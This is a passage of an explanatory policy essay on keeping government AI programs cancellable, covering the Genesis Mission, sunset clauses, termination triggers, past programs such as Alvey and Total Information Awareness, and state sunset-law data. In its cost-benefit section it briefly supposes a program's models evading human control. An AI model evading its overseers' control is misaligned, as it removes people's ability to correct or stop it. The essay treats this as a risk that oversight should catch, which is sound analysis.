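# Keeping national AI programs cancellable: sunset clauses, milestone reviews and termination triggers

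## What does it mean for a national AI program to be cancellable?

A national AI program is a large AI effort that a government directs and at least partly pays for. Government agencies, national laboratories or contractors may run it. A company that trains a model with its investors' money is not running a national program, however powerful the model, and neither is a ministry that buys chatbot subscriptions for its staff. Public officials decide to start a national program and could in principle decide to stop it.

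A national AI program is cancellable if a deliberate decision can stop it within a known time and at a bearable cost, and if it then stays stopped. The reason for stopping might be danger or expense. Running out of money by accident in a bad budget year doesn't count, because nobody has decided to stop the program and the money may return the next year. Stopping can be hard in practice because large programs acquire staff, suppliers and supporters in the legislature. An AI program also produces model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can keep running the model after the program has closed.

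### A proposed program and an existing one

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Manhattan Project was the U.S. program that built the first atomic bombs during World War II. Congress created the 12-member Commission in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects national security, and all the members voted for the report.

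The Commission defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are two different goals, possibly reached years apart. A program with an unclear goal has no natural point at which its managers can declare success and end it, so the other ways of ending it matter more.

The Commission lists two actions. Congress would give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority, so that agencies could contract with AI, cloud and data center companies for several years at a time instead of year by year. The secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the higher of two priority levels for defense orders, which requires suppliers to fill those orders ahead of their other customers' orders. Both actions would make the program faster, and the first would also make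 it more expensive to interrupt. The recommendation has no end date, scheduled review or condition for stopping, and it contains nothing on safety testing. But it is only a short paragraph with two bullet points, so the omissions are weak evidence of what the commissioners would accept in a bill.

The Genesis Mission already exists. President Trump created it on November 24, 2025, with Executive Order 14363 (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, Federal Register, 2025). Trump, too, invokes the Manhattan Project in the order, but the mission's purpose is to apply AI to scientific research. The energy secretary must build and operate a platform that joins government supercomputers, federal scientific datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories. The president's science adviser provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science,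 directs the mission.

The Genesis Mission's best-known goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research. This goal appears in the Department of Energy's launch statement, *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), but not in the executive order. The deadline is "within a decade", according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). The 26 challenges are scientific problems on which the department wants to use the platform.

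Under the order, the energy secretary must review the list of challenges each year, in consultation with the science adviser and an interagency council. The secretary must also send the president a yearly report on the platform's capabilities, users, research results, partnerships and any further authority it needs. But the people who run the program carry out both reviews, and the order attaches no consequences to either. The report does not have to cover risk. The order contains no end date, no independent review and no rule for stopping the program.

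### Three tests

A national AI program is cancellable if someone can decide to stop it, that decision can be carried out, and the program then stays stopped.

Deciding to cancel a program requires a person or body with the legal power to stop it and an occasion to use that power. In the United States, that power is split between two kinds of law passed by Congress. An authorization permits a program to exist and sets out what it may do, and an appropriation funds it. Congress can leave an authorized program unfunded, and it can keep funding a program whose authorization has lapsed, so ending only the authorization or only the funding may not end the program.

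The Genesis Mission had no expiry date, but some of its likely funding did. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025), points out that an executive order can create neither funding nor new legal authority. The mission therefore began on powers and money that the Energy Department already had. The paper identifies one likely source in a 2025 budget law, in which Congress gave the department $150 million, available through September 2026, for work on AI models, including "self-improving" ones.

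A president could now revoke the order with a signature, and Congress could refuse to fund the mission. The House of Representatives' *GENESIS Act* (2025), a bill that Representative Kennedy of Utah introduced eight days after the order, has one operative sentence. It would give the order "the force and effect of law", with no expiry date or other new way to stop the program. A president who wanted to end the mission outright would then need both houses to pass a repeal.

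Legislators have several devices for forcing a decision that might otherwise never come up:

- A sunset clause ends a law, power or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it.
- A milestone review is a scheduled assessment that a program must pass before it receives its next stage of money or authority.
- A termination trigger is a condition, written down in advance, whose occurrence requires the program or part of it to stop.

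A sunset clause, milestone review or termination trigger must exist in more than name. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists six "Phase I" and twelve "Phase II" projects. These labels suggest a staged program with a review between phases, but the announcement does not mention a test that a Phase I project must pass to reach Phase II.

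To carry out the stop, somebody has to end contracts, switch off computing jobs, reassign staff and account for every copy of the weights. The government may also face termination liability, which is the money it owes contractors for ending their contracts early. Revoking the Genesis order would not by itself end the 297 projects in the mission's first-year cohort, let alone the work at the 15 or so agencies that have since joined. The Commission's program would be even harder to shut down if it used multiyear contracts, because companies can claim compensation for each additional year under contract.

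A cancelled program also has to stay cancelled, which is easy to overlook because news coverage ends with the cancellation. Reconstitution is the return of a cancelled program under another name, agency or budget line. If a ban identifies a program only by its title, renaming the program can be enough to evade it. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order in September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence"; the Energy Department's announcements now use "Super Intelligence" instead. A lasting prohibition would have to describe the activity, such as training models above a certain size with public money.

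### What the option to stop is worth

Keeping a national AI program cancellable matters because the government doesn't know at the start whether the work will prove dangerous. It will know more later, but that knowledge is only useful if somebody can still act on it.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the program turns up a dangerous finding, such as evidence that its models evade human control. If the program carries on after such a finding, it does harm of 300 that stopping would have avoided. (The unit could be billions of dollars; it makes no difference to the reasoning.) Stopping costs 20, for ending contracts and closing sites. Keeping the option open costs 5 whether or not anyone ever uses it, because reviewers need salaries and companies charge more for contracts that the government can break. If officials always act on a dangerous finding,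 the option is worth

0.20 × (300 − 20) − 5 = 51.

Officials may not always act on a warning, because they doubt the finding, fear for their careers or lack the votes. If they act with probability *q*, the option is worth 56*q* − 5. On these numbers, it breaks even when officials act on about one warning in eleven (*q* = 5/56, or about 9%).

The other two tests fit into the same arithmetic:

| Assumption | Value of the option |
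|---|---|
| Officials always act on a dangerous finding | 51 |
| Officials act half the time | 23 |
| Officials never act | −5 |
| Officials always act, but stopping costs 200 instead of 20 | 15 |
| Officials always act, but half the time the program returns and does the full harm | 21 |

The option to cancel is still worth having if it has only one of these weaknesses, but together they can make it worthless. If stopping costs 200 and the program also comes back half the time, the government pays 200 to avoid an expected harm of 150, and it would do better to let the program run. All three tests are needed because a strong power to decide is worth little if stopping is ruinously expensive and the program soon returns.

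The example favors the option to cancel by assuming that every alarm is genuine. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a false alarm, in which officials shut down a harmless program, incur the exit cost of 20 and lose whatever the program would have achieved. Those lost benefits would have to reach 490 to reduce the option's value to zero. Supporters of a crash program expect great benefits from AGI, so they might consider a loss of that size plausible.

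### The argument for firm commitment

Those supporters believe that coming second would be a disaster. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that a country that leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power and enjoy the economic benefits far into the century. Some members of Congress view Genesis the same way. Their *Letter to Secretary Wright in Support of the Genesis Mission* (2026), published by Rep. Wittman's office, presents the mission as a public commitment to come first in "the defining geopolitical contest" of the century.

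Another argument against making a program cancellable is that it discourages investment. Data centers and power plants take years to build and longer to pay for themselves. A company that fears its customer may cancel will charge more, build less or decline the work, and a scientist with a secure job may hesitate to join. Gil calls Genesis "a decade-long endeavor" and told the reporter Lindsey Wilkinson that it cannot reach the intended scale unless Congress takes ownership of it (Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Opponents who could never win a vote against the program might also use a scheduled review to weaken it gradually. It is also unclear how rivals abroad would interpret an exit clause.

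In the example, this amounts to claiming that keeping the option costs much more than 5. The option is worth keeping until its cost reaches 56 if officials always act, or 28 if they act half the time. The cost could plausibly exceed that for a program in which a few months' delay really would decide a contest between great powers.

But much of what investors need is assurance of payment, and a government can give them that without promising to continue, by agreeing in advance to cover a builder's costs if it pulls out. This raises the exit cost, which in the example could climb from 20 to 275 before the option lost all its value. The argument for commitment is therefore good against vague or arbitrary powers to stop, but weaker against powers with published conditions and a known exit cost. Compensation does not solve the problem of speed, because it cannot restore the time a program loses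 waiting for a review.

Some people who want a large national AI program don't want it modeled on a race. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a RAND fellow, and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, prefer the Apollo moon program to the Manhattan Project as a model. Each of those programs cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year, which Chessen and Martell put at $100 billion today. Their program would be public and civilian, and it would fund safety research and rigorous testing. They warn that a secret military program could set off the arms race Washington wants to avoid. Openness would help with the first test, because outsiders could see a dangerous finding and press for a decision. But their plan also lacks an end date or stopping rule, and a program that paid for schools, power plants and help for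 small businesses would have more defenders than a secret laboratory if someone tried to close it.

### Yearly budgets and fast-moving models

All of this assumes that a decision to stop can be made in time. Congress approves funding once a year and is often late. Wilkinson reported that in late November 2026, more than seven weeks into the 2027 fiscal year, Congress had not yet passed the year's appropriations for Genesis. The Energy Department was running on a stopgap law that held funding at the previous year's level until December 11. The yearly budget is in theory a regular chance to stop a program, but under a stopgap the program continues because Congress hasn't decided.

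The Genesis order has a similar imbalance. Trump gave the energy secretary 270 days to demonstrate a first working version of the platform and a year to file the first report on it.

AI developers release new leading models several times a year. Suppose that some worrying capability doubles every six months. It would grow fourfold between one yearly budget and the next, and about a thousandfold over the life of a five-year sunset clause. The six-month figure is an assumption, and capability can't really be measured by a single number, but even one doubling a year would mean 32-fold growth over five years. Legislators who set the terms of a five-year sunset clause would be writing them for a technology that will have largely disappeared by the time the clause takes effect.

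The Center for American Progress says in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* that the potential threat from automated AI research, in which AI systems help build their successors, is time-sensitive enough for Congress to act decisively. It proposes a committee drawn from both houses. This could give Congress expertise and a place to start, but members would still have to hold hearings, agree on a text and pass it.

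Allowing a quick pause followed by a slower final decision seems more workable than shortening every deadline. An official or board with authority to act between votes could pause the program when a termination trigger occurs, and Congress could then take the months it needs to decide whether to make the pause permanent. A six-month sunset would instead require Congress to renew the program twice a year, when it already struggles with one budget. Officials would get tired of the exercise, or would renew without reading. Sunset clauses and yearly budgets would remain useful against cost overruns and drift, which build up slowly enough for Congress to catch them at scheduled votes.

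## How did earlier national AI programs end?

Governments have funded AI research since the 1960s. Britain's Alvey Programme and Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project ran for their full fixed terms, but other efforts had their funding cut. A British research council lost confidence in AI and cut its funding after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill. In the US, a Pentagon official cut AI funding under the Strategic Computing Initiative, and Congress defunded Total Information Awareness, a data-mining program meant to catch terrorists.

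| Program | Public money | Planned term | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI grants before 1973 | No separate AI budget | None | Research council's loss of confidence |
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | About ¥54 billion | About ten years from 1982 | End of term |
| Alvey (UK) | About £200 million of a £350 million total | Five years, to June 1988 | End of term |
| Strategic Computing (US) | About $1 billion | Ten years from 1983 | Cuts inside the agency from 1987, then end of term |
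| Total Information Awareness (US) | $317 million, fiscal 2001–2003 | Prototype within three to five years | Act of Congress, 2003 |

### Programs that reached their end date

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted the Fifth Generation project to produce a new kind of computer that would reason from stored knowledge. Its engineers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. They were to build a prototype by the end of the project, according to *Aim of the Project* by ICOT, the institute that did the work. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the ministry spent ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) between 1982 and 1992 and employed about 100 young engineers. A Wikipedia article, *Fifth Generation Computer*, says the project ran until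 1994 and cost nearly ¥57 billion. The later date and higher cost may include a follow-on project, which was still being planned when Kahaner wrote *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993).

Engineers on Japan's Fifth Generation project built five models of computer, one with 512 processors. Two are now in Tokyo's National Science Museum, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. The project had less success with commercial products. Watkins reproduces part of a June 1992 *New York Times* article headlined "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation". Executives told the newspaper that such programs could be worthwhile even without useful products, and one benefit was the hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers the project had trained.

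Foreign computer scientists evaluated Japan's Fifth Generation project only late in its run. Shapiro (1992) wrote his evaluation in June of the project's last year. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven considered the original plan the most valuable part and thought it as relevant as it had been in 1982. Reviews at that stage could influence a successor, but stopping the project would no longer have saved much money. The successor, the Real World Computing project, was already getting under way. The end date closed one project without ending the government's support for large computing programs, though this wasn't reconstitution, because nobody had cancelled anything.

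Alvey was partly a response to the Japanese project. When the British government announced it in April 1983, ministers spoke of the "increasing threat of overseas competition" (Hansard, the record of Parliament, 1983). Two ministries and a research council ran the program jointly (Hansard 1988). AI, under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems", was one of four main lines of work, so only part of the £350 million budget was for AI. The government paid about £200 million of the total and companies paid the rest. *Policy-making in information technology* (Keliher 1987) gives June 1988 as the scheduled end.

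As early as October 1985, the MP Chris Smith asked what support would follow Alvey. The minister replied that researchers and companies were still forming their views and that the government also had European proposals to consider (Hansard 1985). The government never funded a second phase, according to the Wikipedia article *AI winter*. Ministers did not need to cancel Alvey because it had a fixed term, and a fixed-term program ends unless someone decides to renew it. The stopgap budgets that have funded the Genesis Mission instead keep a program running by default. Two research programs are too few to establish how well expiry dates work across government.

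Alvey was evaluated more than the other programs. *Real-time evaluation and the management of mission-oriented research* (Guy and Georghiou, 1989) describes an evaluation designed to follow the work as it happened. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, published *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (1988) three months before the program's scheduled end. The full official assessment, Guy's *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (1991), came three years after that date. Brian Oakley, who directed Alvey from 1983 to 1987, concedes in *Look Back in Alvey* that its impact was apparently "less than optimal", but credits it with better collaboration between companies and universities and with a pool of skilled technologists. As a former director, he had reason to look for such benefits, though the Japanese project's defenders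 also pointed to the people it had trained.

### Programs that officials cut

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council funded AI through grants from its computer science money, and there was no national AI program with its own budget. The two main groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex. Edinburgh wanted to buy the American computer that most US researchers used. The council worried about the cost, as the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) recounts, and its chairman commissioned Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge who had never worked in AI, to survey the whole field.

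Lighthill spent about two months reading and talking to researchers. He divided AI into three parts in the resulting volume, Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). He saw respectable progress, if many disappointed hopes, in two of them, advanced automation and the use of computers to study the nervous system. The third was a "bridge" of basic research between the two, which he identified mainly with building robots. He thought progress there was more disappointing and the reasons for doing the work were hard to make out.

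The council presented Lighthill's review as independent and printed replies alongside it, including a hostile one from Donald Michie of Edinburgh. But Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows from Lighthill's papers that the council gave him a preliminary steer. Michie was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty. A funder can choose a reviewer likely to agree with it, whether it doubts a program or wants it to continue.

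The Lighthill report caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and at the council that lasted almost a decade, according to the overview that now precedes its text. It is less clear how much research stopped. The Wikipedia article refers to the "complete dismantling" of AI research in England, but lists Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex as places where it continued. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) argues that the wider AI community grew steadily through the 1970s. In a 1982 letter quoted by Agar, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He was defending his own record, but he is unlikely to have made this claim if the department had closed.

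Lighthill had objected that the research wasn't promising, and the money came back once expert opinion changed. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973. In October 1982 he co-wrote a review that recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, and the research council's plans for AI soon became part of Alvey.

The Strategic Computing Initiative was a program of the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the standard account, dates it from 1983 to 1993. *Computer technology*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a ten-year, billion-dollar effort with a proposed application for each service: an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army.

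DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, sold the program to Washington partly by saying what the technology would be used for. His colleague Robert Kahn, the program's early champion, thought such forecasts were rather futile, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Specific promises helped Cooper get the money, but they also gave later officials something to measure the results against.

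By the late 1980s the program was clearly going to fall short of its goals for machine intelligence, and insiders blamed poor integration, organization and communication. Jack Schwartz, who became head of DARPA's computing office in 1987, cut AI funding, according to the Wikipedia article *Strategic Computing Initiative*. So the decisive cut came from an official inside the agency, without a vote in Congress. In the 2000s DARPA returned to one of the program's goals, driverless vehicles, with a series of races called the Grand Challenges.

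### How Congress ended Total Information Awareness

DARPA set up its Information Awareness Office in January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks, under the retired admiral John Poindexter. The office's Total Information Awareness (TIA) program was meant to combine machine translation, pattern recognition and other tools into a system that would search large numbers of records, such as airline tickets, car rentals and visa applications, for signs of a planned attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* puts funding for all the office's projects at $137.5 million in fiscal 2003 and the request for 2004 at $169.2 million. Only $10 million of the 2003 money was for combining the tools into one system, which is why officials and critics quoted such different budgets.

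Critics feared that the system would put millions of innocent people under suspicion. Early in 2003 Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden that would cut off the money unless the administration delivered a detailed report on the program by May 20. This termination trigger was weak because it depended on the report's delivery, not on its findings. DARPA's report is dated May 20, but Congress ended the program anyway four months later.

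Section 8131 of the defense spending act, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), barred money from "this or any other Act" from going to TIA. It defined TIA to include its individual components and "any successor program" in any part of the federal government, so changing the name would not have been enough to escape the ban. Wyden said "The lights are out" in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003).

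But Congress also let two groups of projects continue. The first, which stayed openly at DARPA, consisted of work on detecting disease outbreaks, two wargaming projects and several language projects. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* counts eight in all, with requested budgets of $51.2 million, or about 30% of the 2004 request. House and Senate negotiators said these were not components of TIA, although DARPA's own budget documents had listed one of the wargaming projects as part of the system.

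The second group went into the secret intelligence budget. The ban did not apply to "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which Congress authorized in a classified annex to the act. Agencies could deploy these tools only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who weren't US citizens. The description of the tools fits much of TIA, which the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) describes as an effort to develop tools for information analysis, collaboration and decision support.

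### Where the work went

The most detailed account is Shane Harris's *TIA Lives On* (National Journal, 2006), based on internal documents and anonymous intelligence sources. Harris reported that two major parts of TIA had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a research office at National Security Agency (NSA) headquarters.

At least two parts of TIA continued under new names. One was the prototype system that tied the other tools together, which the consulting firm Hicks & Associates had won a $19 million contract to build in late 2002. After Congress acted, an executive at the firm told subcontractors by email that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that the work would now be called "Basketball". A public Pentagon document shows that Basketball had funding until at least September 2004 and describes it in the same words as the original TIA contract. Another part,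 Genoa II, was software to help analysts and policymakers anticipate attacks. It was renamed "Topsail" and won a new $3.7 million contract in October 2005, but by February 2006 it was being cancelled for lack of funds.

The Associated Press had reported earlier, in a story CBS News carried as *Fed Data-Mining Research Lives On*, that some of the 18 data-mining projects in another part of the program, Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, also survived. Congress had also left alone a separate $64 million ARDA program that used some of the same researchers. The National Research Council repeats Harris's findings and cites his article, so its history doesn't independently confirm them. The matching contract language and the emails are strong evidence that Basketball and Topsail were transferred. It is unknown whether the NSA ever used TIA's tools to eavesdrop inside the United States, and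 Harris's documents don't show that it did.

Congress had authorized at least some of the classified work, so not all of this was done in defiance of it. But the lawmakers who had fought the program couldn't easily follow what became of it. At a public hearing in February 2006, Wyden, by then a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked whether Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. The director of national intelligence and the FBI director said they didn't know. General Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, offered to answer in closed session.

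When TIA lost its funding, the PARC research center stopped developing a "privacy appliance" for the program, a device that would have stood between analysts and personal data, controlled what they could see and recorded their searches. The National Research Council concluded that Congress's action immediately moved data mining out of public view and freed it from earlier legal restrictions. A government that closes an AI program because it is dangerous could make the same mistake by ending the safety research while a classified copy of the models stays in use.

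### Stopping a program that works

Most of these programs ended because their results were disappointing. Lighthill and Schwartz saw too little progress, and it was hard to justify extending Alvey or the Fifth Generation project based on what they had produced. A program with poor results is relatively easy to stop, because its supporters have less to defend and other researchers want the money.

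Ending a dangerous AI program would probably mean giving up its best results so far, a choice officials did not face in any of the five programs. Evidence that a model can evade human control, for instance, is most likely to come from a very capable model.

Total Information Awareness (TIA) is the closest precedent, because Congress acted out of fear of what a working system could do. However, TIA was still unfinished research, and the feared harm was misuse by the government, not a loss of human control. Its supporters still believed in it enough to find another sponsor. This is a single case from soon after September 11, when a secret budget was available, so it can't show how often cancelled programs find new sponsors. NASA's cancelled Constellation moon program returned as the Space Launch System, which suggests that programs can survive cancellation without secrecy.

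The five programs were also tiny by present standards. The four with known budgets cost a little over $2 billion in total before adjusting for inflation, or about $7 billion if that is tripled as a rough adjustment. A program on the scale of Apollo, which Chessen and Martell put at $100 billion a year, would spend $7 billion in less than a month. The largest technology companies, which are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure in 2026, together spend that much in about a week. Genesis is closer in scale to the earlier programs, since the $150 million that Congress gave the Energy Department for AI models in 2025 is close to TIA's 2003 budget.

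These programs were so small that they show little about the cost of shutting down a crash program with data centers, power contracts and thousands of staff. Their size may also have made them easier to hide. ARDA could take over a $19 million software contract without the public noticing, which would be much harder with a large data center. The weights of a model trained there would be easier to hide than the data center, because they would fit on a few disks.

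## How often do sunset clauses end agencies and programs?

Sunset clauses seldom end large agencies or programs. Most of the evidence comes from American states, which have put expiry dates on their agencies since Colorado passed the first such law in 1976. Congress never adopted a general sunset law. The Senate passed a bill in 1978, but interest declined in the 1980s as growing deficits drew members' attention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. Congress instead puts expiry dates on individual measures, such as tax cuts and some surveillance powers.

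### How an agency expires in Texas

Texas passed its sunset law in 1977. Most state agencies have an expiry date, typically set 12 years ahead, and an agency ceases to exist on that date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. The Sunset Advisory Commission, which reviews the agencies, consists of ten legislators and two members of the public and has about 30 staff.

The Texas Health and Human Services Commission is going through the sunset process now. The Texas Legislature's *Sunset Provision* for the agency sets it to expire on September 1, 2027 unless legislators renew it.

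1. **Self-evaluation.** The agency reports on its own performance and problems. This report was due by September 2025, two years before the expiry date.
2. **Staff review.** The Sunset Commission's staff spend three to eight months interviewing employees, policymakers and interest groups and studying performance records. They then publish their recommendations.
3. **Public hearing.** The agency responds and anyone may testify. The hearing for this agency took place on December 2–3, 2026, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Public Comment Deadline*.
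4. **Recommendation.** About a month after a hearing, the commissioners vote on each staff proposal, including whether the agency should continue.
5. **Legislation.** Staff help turn the decisions into a bill, which both houses must pass. If no bill passes, the agency expires.

Under the Texas Legislature's *Texas Sunset Act*, an expired agency has one more year to wind up its business, and it normally keeps its full powers during that year. Its contracts stay valid, and the governor must name another agency to carry them out, including any unfinished construction. An AI program that expired on these terms could train models for another year, and its data center would still be built.

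The act lists 14 criteria for a review, among them efficiency, overlap with other agencies, handling of complaints and cybersecurity. None of them covers the risk that the agency's work could cause a disaster. For agencies that license occupations, the act excludes "speculative threats" from the harms that can justify regulation. That exclusion is sensible for an occupation like hairdressing, but reviewers of an AI program would need criteria that let them consider a danger before anyone has been hurt.

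### How many agencies ended

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* gives the Texas totals since 1977. For the country as a whole, *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982) reports an early survey of 35 states, carried out for the campaign group Common Cause. *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* (McNeely) cites a later count by the National Conference of State Legislatures. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) collects more recent results from 11 states, and *Sunset Commissions* (Center for Effective Government, 2006) describes South Carolina's experience.

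| Where and when | Reviews | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 states, 1976–1981 | Nearly 1,500 | Almost 20% ended | Stephens |
| Nationwide, 1976–1989 | Not given | About 13% ended | McNeely |
| South Carolina, 20 years to 1998 | 117 | 2 agencies ended (under 2%) | Center for Effective Government |
| 11 states, 2005–2014 | 505 | 21% ended; 11% without Ohio | Baugus and Bose |
| Texas, 1977–2025 | 603 | 42 ended (7%); 54 more ended with their functions transferred or consolidated (9%) | Sunset Advisory Commission |

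The higher figures include many bodies that hardly existed. Mississippi scheduled 16 agencies for review in 1980 and found that only one was still functioning. Ohio reviews an unusually large number of small boards and ad hoc committees, and it accounted for 79 of the 104 terminations that Baugus and Bose counted. Four of the 11 states they studied had no terminations. In Texas, as in most states, the agencies that closed were mostly minor, and many closed in the first years.

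South Carolina's auditors recommended ending 15 programs or agencies, but only two minor agencies closed. The legislature repealed the sunset law in 1998 because the reviews cost far more than the closures saved. Legislators elsewhere also overruled their reviewers, and officials in Stephens's survey named pressure from professional associations as the main reason.

Most of these reviews concerned licensing boards and other regulators, so the percentages probably overstate the chance of ending a national AI program, which would have far more money, staff and contractors behind it. On the other hand, people expect licensing boards to continue indefinitely, and their renewal is routine. Britain's Alvey Programme was a five-year research project, and ministers let it end. An AI program that Congress set up as a fixed-term project would be easier to end than one set up as a permanent agency with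 a renewal date.

### Ending an agency but keeping its work

In 2023 one group bought 99% of the roughly 26 million possible ticket combinations in a Texas lottery draw and won $95 million. Legislators accused the Texas Lottery Commission of aiding potential money laundering. The agency was then due for sunset review, so its opponents only had to block its renewal rather than pass a repeal.

The Texas legislature never passed the Texas Lottery Commission's sunset bill, but it passed another bill that moved the lottery to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. An amendment to end the lottery failed in the House by 71 votes to 58, according to The Texas Tribune's *Legislature clears the way for Texas Lottery to continue* (2025). Legislators' main stated reason for keeping the lottery was the money it provides for public schools, about $1.4 billion in the first 11 months of that fiscal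 year.

Texas abolished its Lottery Commission on September 1, 2025, but most of the agency's nearly 300 employees kept the same offices and jobs and ran the same games, according to The Texas Tribune's *Spared from dissolution, Texas Lottery gets a second chance under new management* (2025). The agency's rules moved a month later to the department that took over the lottery, under the Texas Secretary of State's *Texas Lottery Commission Rule Transfer*. The law that abolished the commission also limited bulk ticket purchases and made it a crime to resell tickets online, but it did very little for anyone who thought the lottery itself was harmful.

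The law also ends the lottery games on September 1, 2029, unless the legislature acts. The equivalent for an AI program would be an expiry date on publicly funded training itself, whichever agency ran it.

### Do agencies improve under the threat of expiry?

Supporters of sunset laws reply that closures are the wrong measure. Stephens describes automatic termination as a way to force legislators to examine agencies they would otherwise ignore. In the Common Cause survey, legislatures changed about a third of the agencies they reviewed, and a third of the states had seen agencies "cleaning shop" before their reviews. Two-thirds of respondents named greater efficiency and accountability as a main benefit. But the respondents were the officials who ran the reviews, and Common Cause had campaigned for sunset laws since 1976.

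Texas has a better record. Since 2001, 80% of the Sunset Commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law. Reviews led Texas to merge four mental health licensing agencies and to cut the number of alcohol licenses and permits from 75 to 36. The commission claims savings of $17 for every dollar it receives, though this figure relies on its own forecasts. It expects the 2025 reforms to save a net $135 million over five years, and a single change to prison rehabilitation programs accounts for $147 million, more than the net total.

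*The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments* (Waller, 2009) tested whether sunset laws affect state budgets. The simplest comparison found slightly lower spending in states with sunset laws, but the difference could have been due to chance. After a fuller analysis of spending and employment data, Waller concluded that the laws reduced state spending while services increased. The gains seemed to come from closer oversight rather than from closing obsolete agencies, and they were largest in states that reviewed every agency. If that is right, regular reviews might achieve much of the benefit without an expiry date.

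*An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) uses state data from 1963 to 2021 to estimate the effect of sunset laws on GDP per person. Its main method, difference-in-differences, compares income changes in states that adopted a law with those over the same years in states that had not. The method gives the right answer only if, after adjusting for known differences, incomes in the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the laws.

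Their largest estimate is an increase of $14,000 per person, or 59.8%. Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute gives 27%, or about $9,000, within ten years of adoption. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* reports the result as a range of 27 to 60%.

Even the bottom of that range is implausible. A 27% gain over ten years would require about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, more than doubling the normal American rate. The proposed cause is that states cleared out low-value agencies and rules, but most of the agencies they closed were minor, and Stephens noted that abolishing such boards would produce no immediate, visible savings. The Cicero Institute's *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* (2024) cites an estimate that freezing regulation at its 1980 level would have made the economy about 25% larger by 2012. Sunset laws would have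 had to achieve more than that in about a third of the time, while leaving most regulation in place.

The timing of the laws is probably part of the problem. Twenty-two states adopted them in 1977 alone, and only three states have never had one, which leaves few to compare with the adopters. Energy prices also rose sharply in the 1970s, raising incomes in oil and gas states such as Texas. If the adjustments miss some of that boom, the missed part is counted as an effect of the sunset law.

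Quandt acknowledges much of this in the summary. The average effect becomes "meaningfully smaller" without the poorly matched states, and some groups of adopters show negative effects. A second method, which compares each state with a weighted blend of similar states, found a robust effect only in Tennessee, of about $3,000 per person. Tennessee's 1991 law makes administrative rules expire within a year unless legislators renew them, so the result provides little evidence about ending agencies. *The Effect of New Legislation on State Economies Within the United States* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, replicates an earlier finding that states grew faster when they added more legal provisions, which is evidence against the idea that fewer laws mean more growth.

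Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which advocates sunset laws, as the institute's *McLaughlin's "The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth"* shows. That is a reason to check the work carefully, which the public data and code make possible. The size of the estimates would be a problem regardless of who produced them.

The case for reform is stronger without the growth figures. A review that made an AI program fix its security or report its test results would be useful even if Congress always renewed the program. But reforming a program is no substitute for cancelling it when reviewers find that the work should stop.

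### Why a legislature can extend its own deadline

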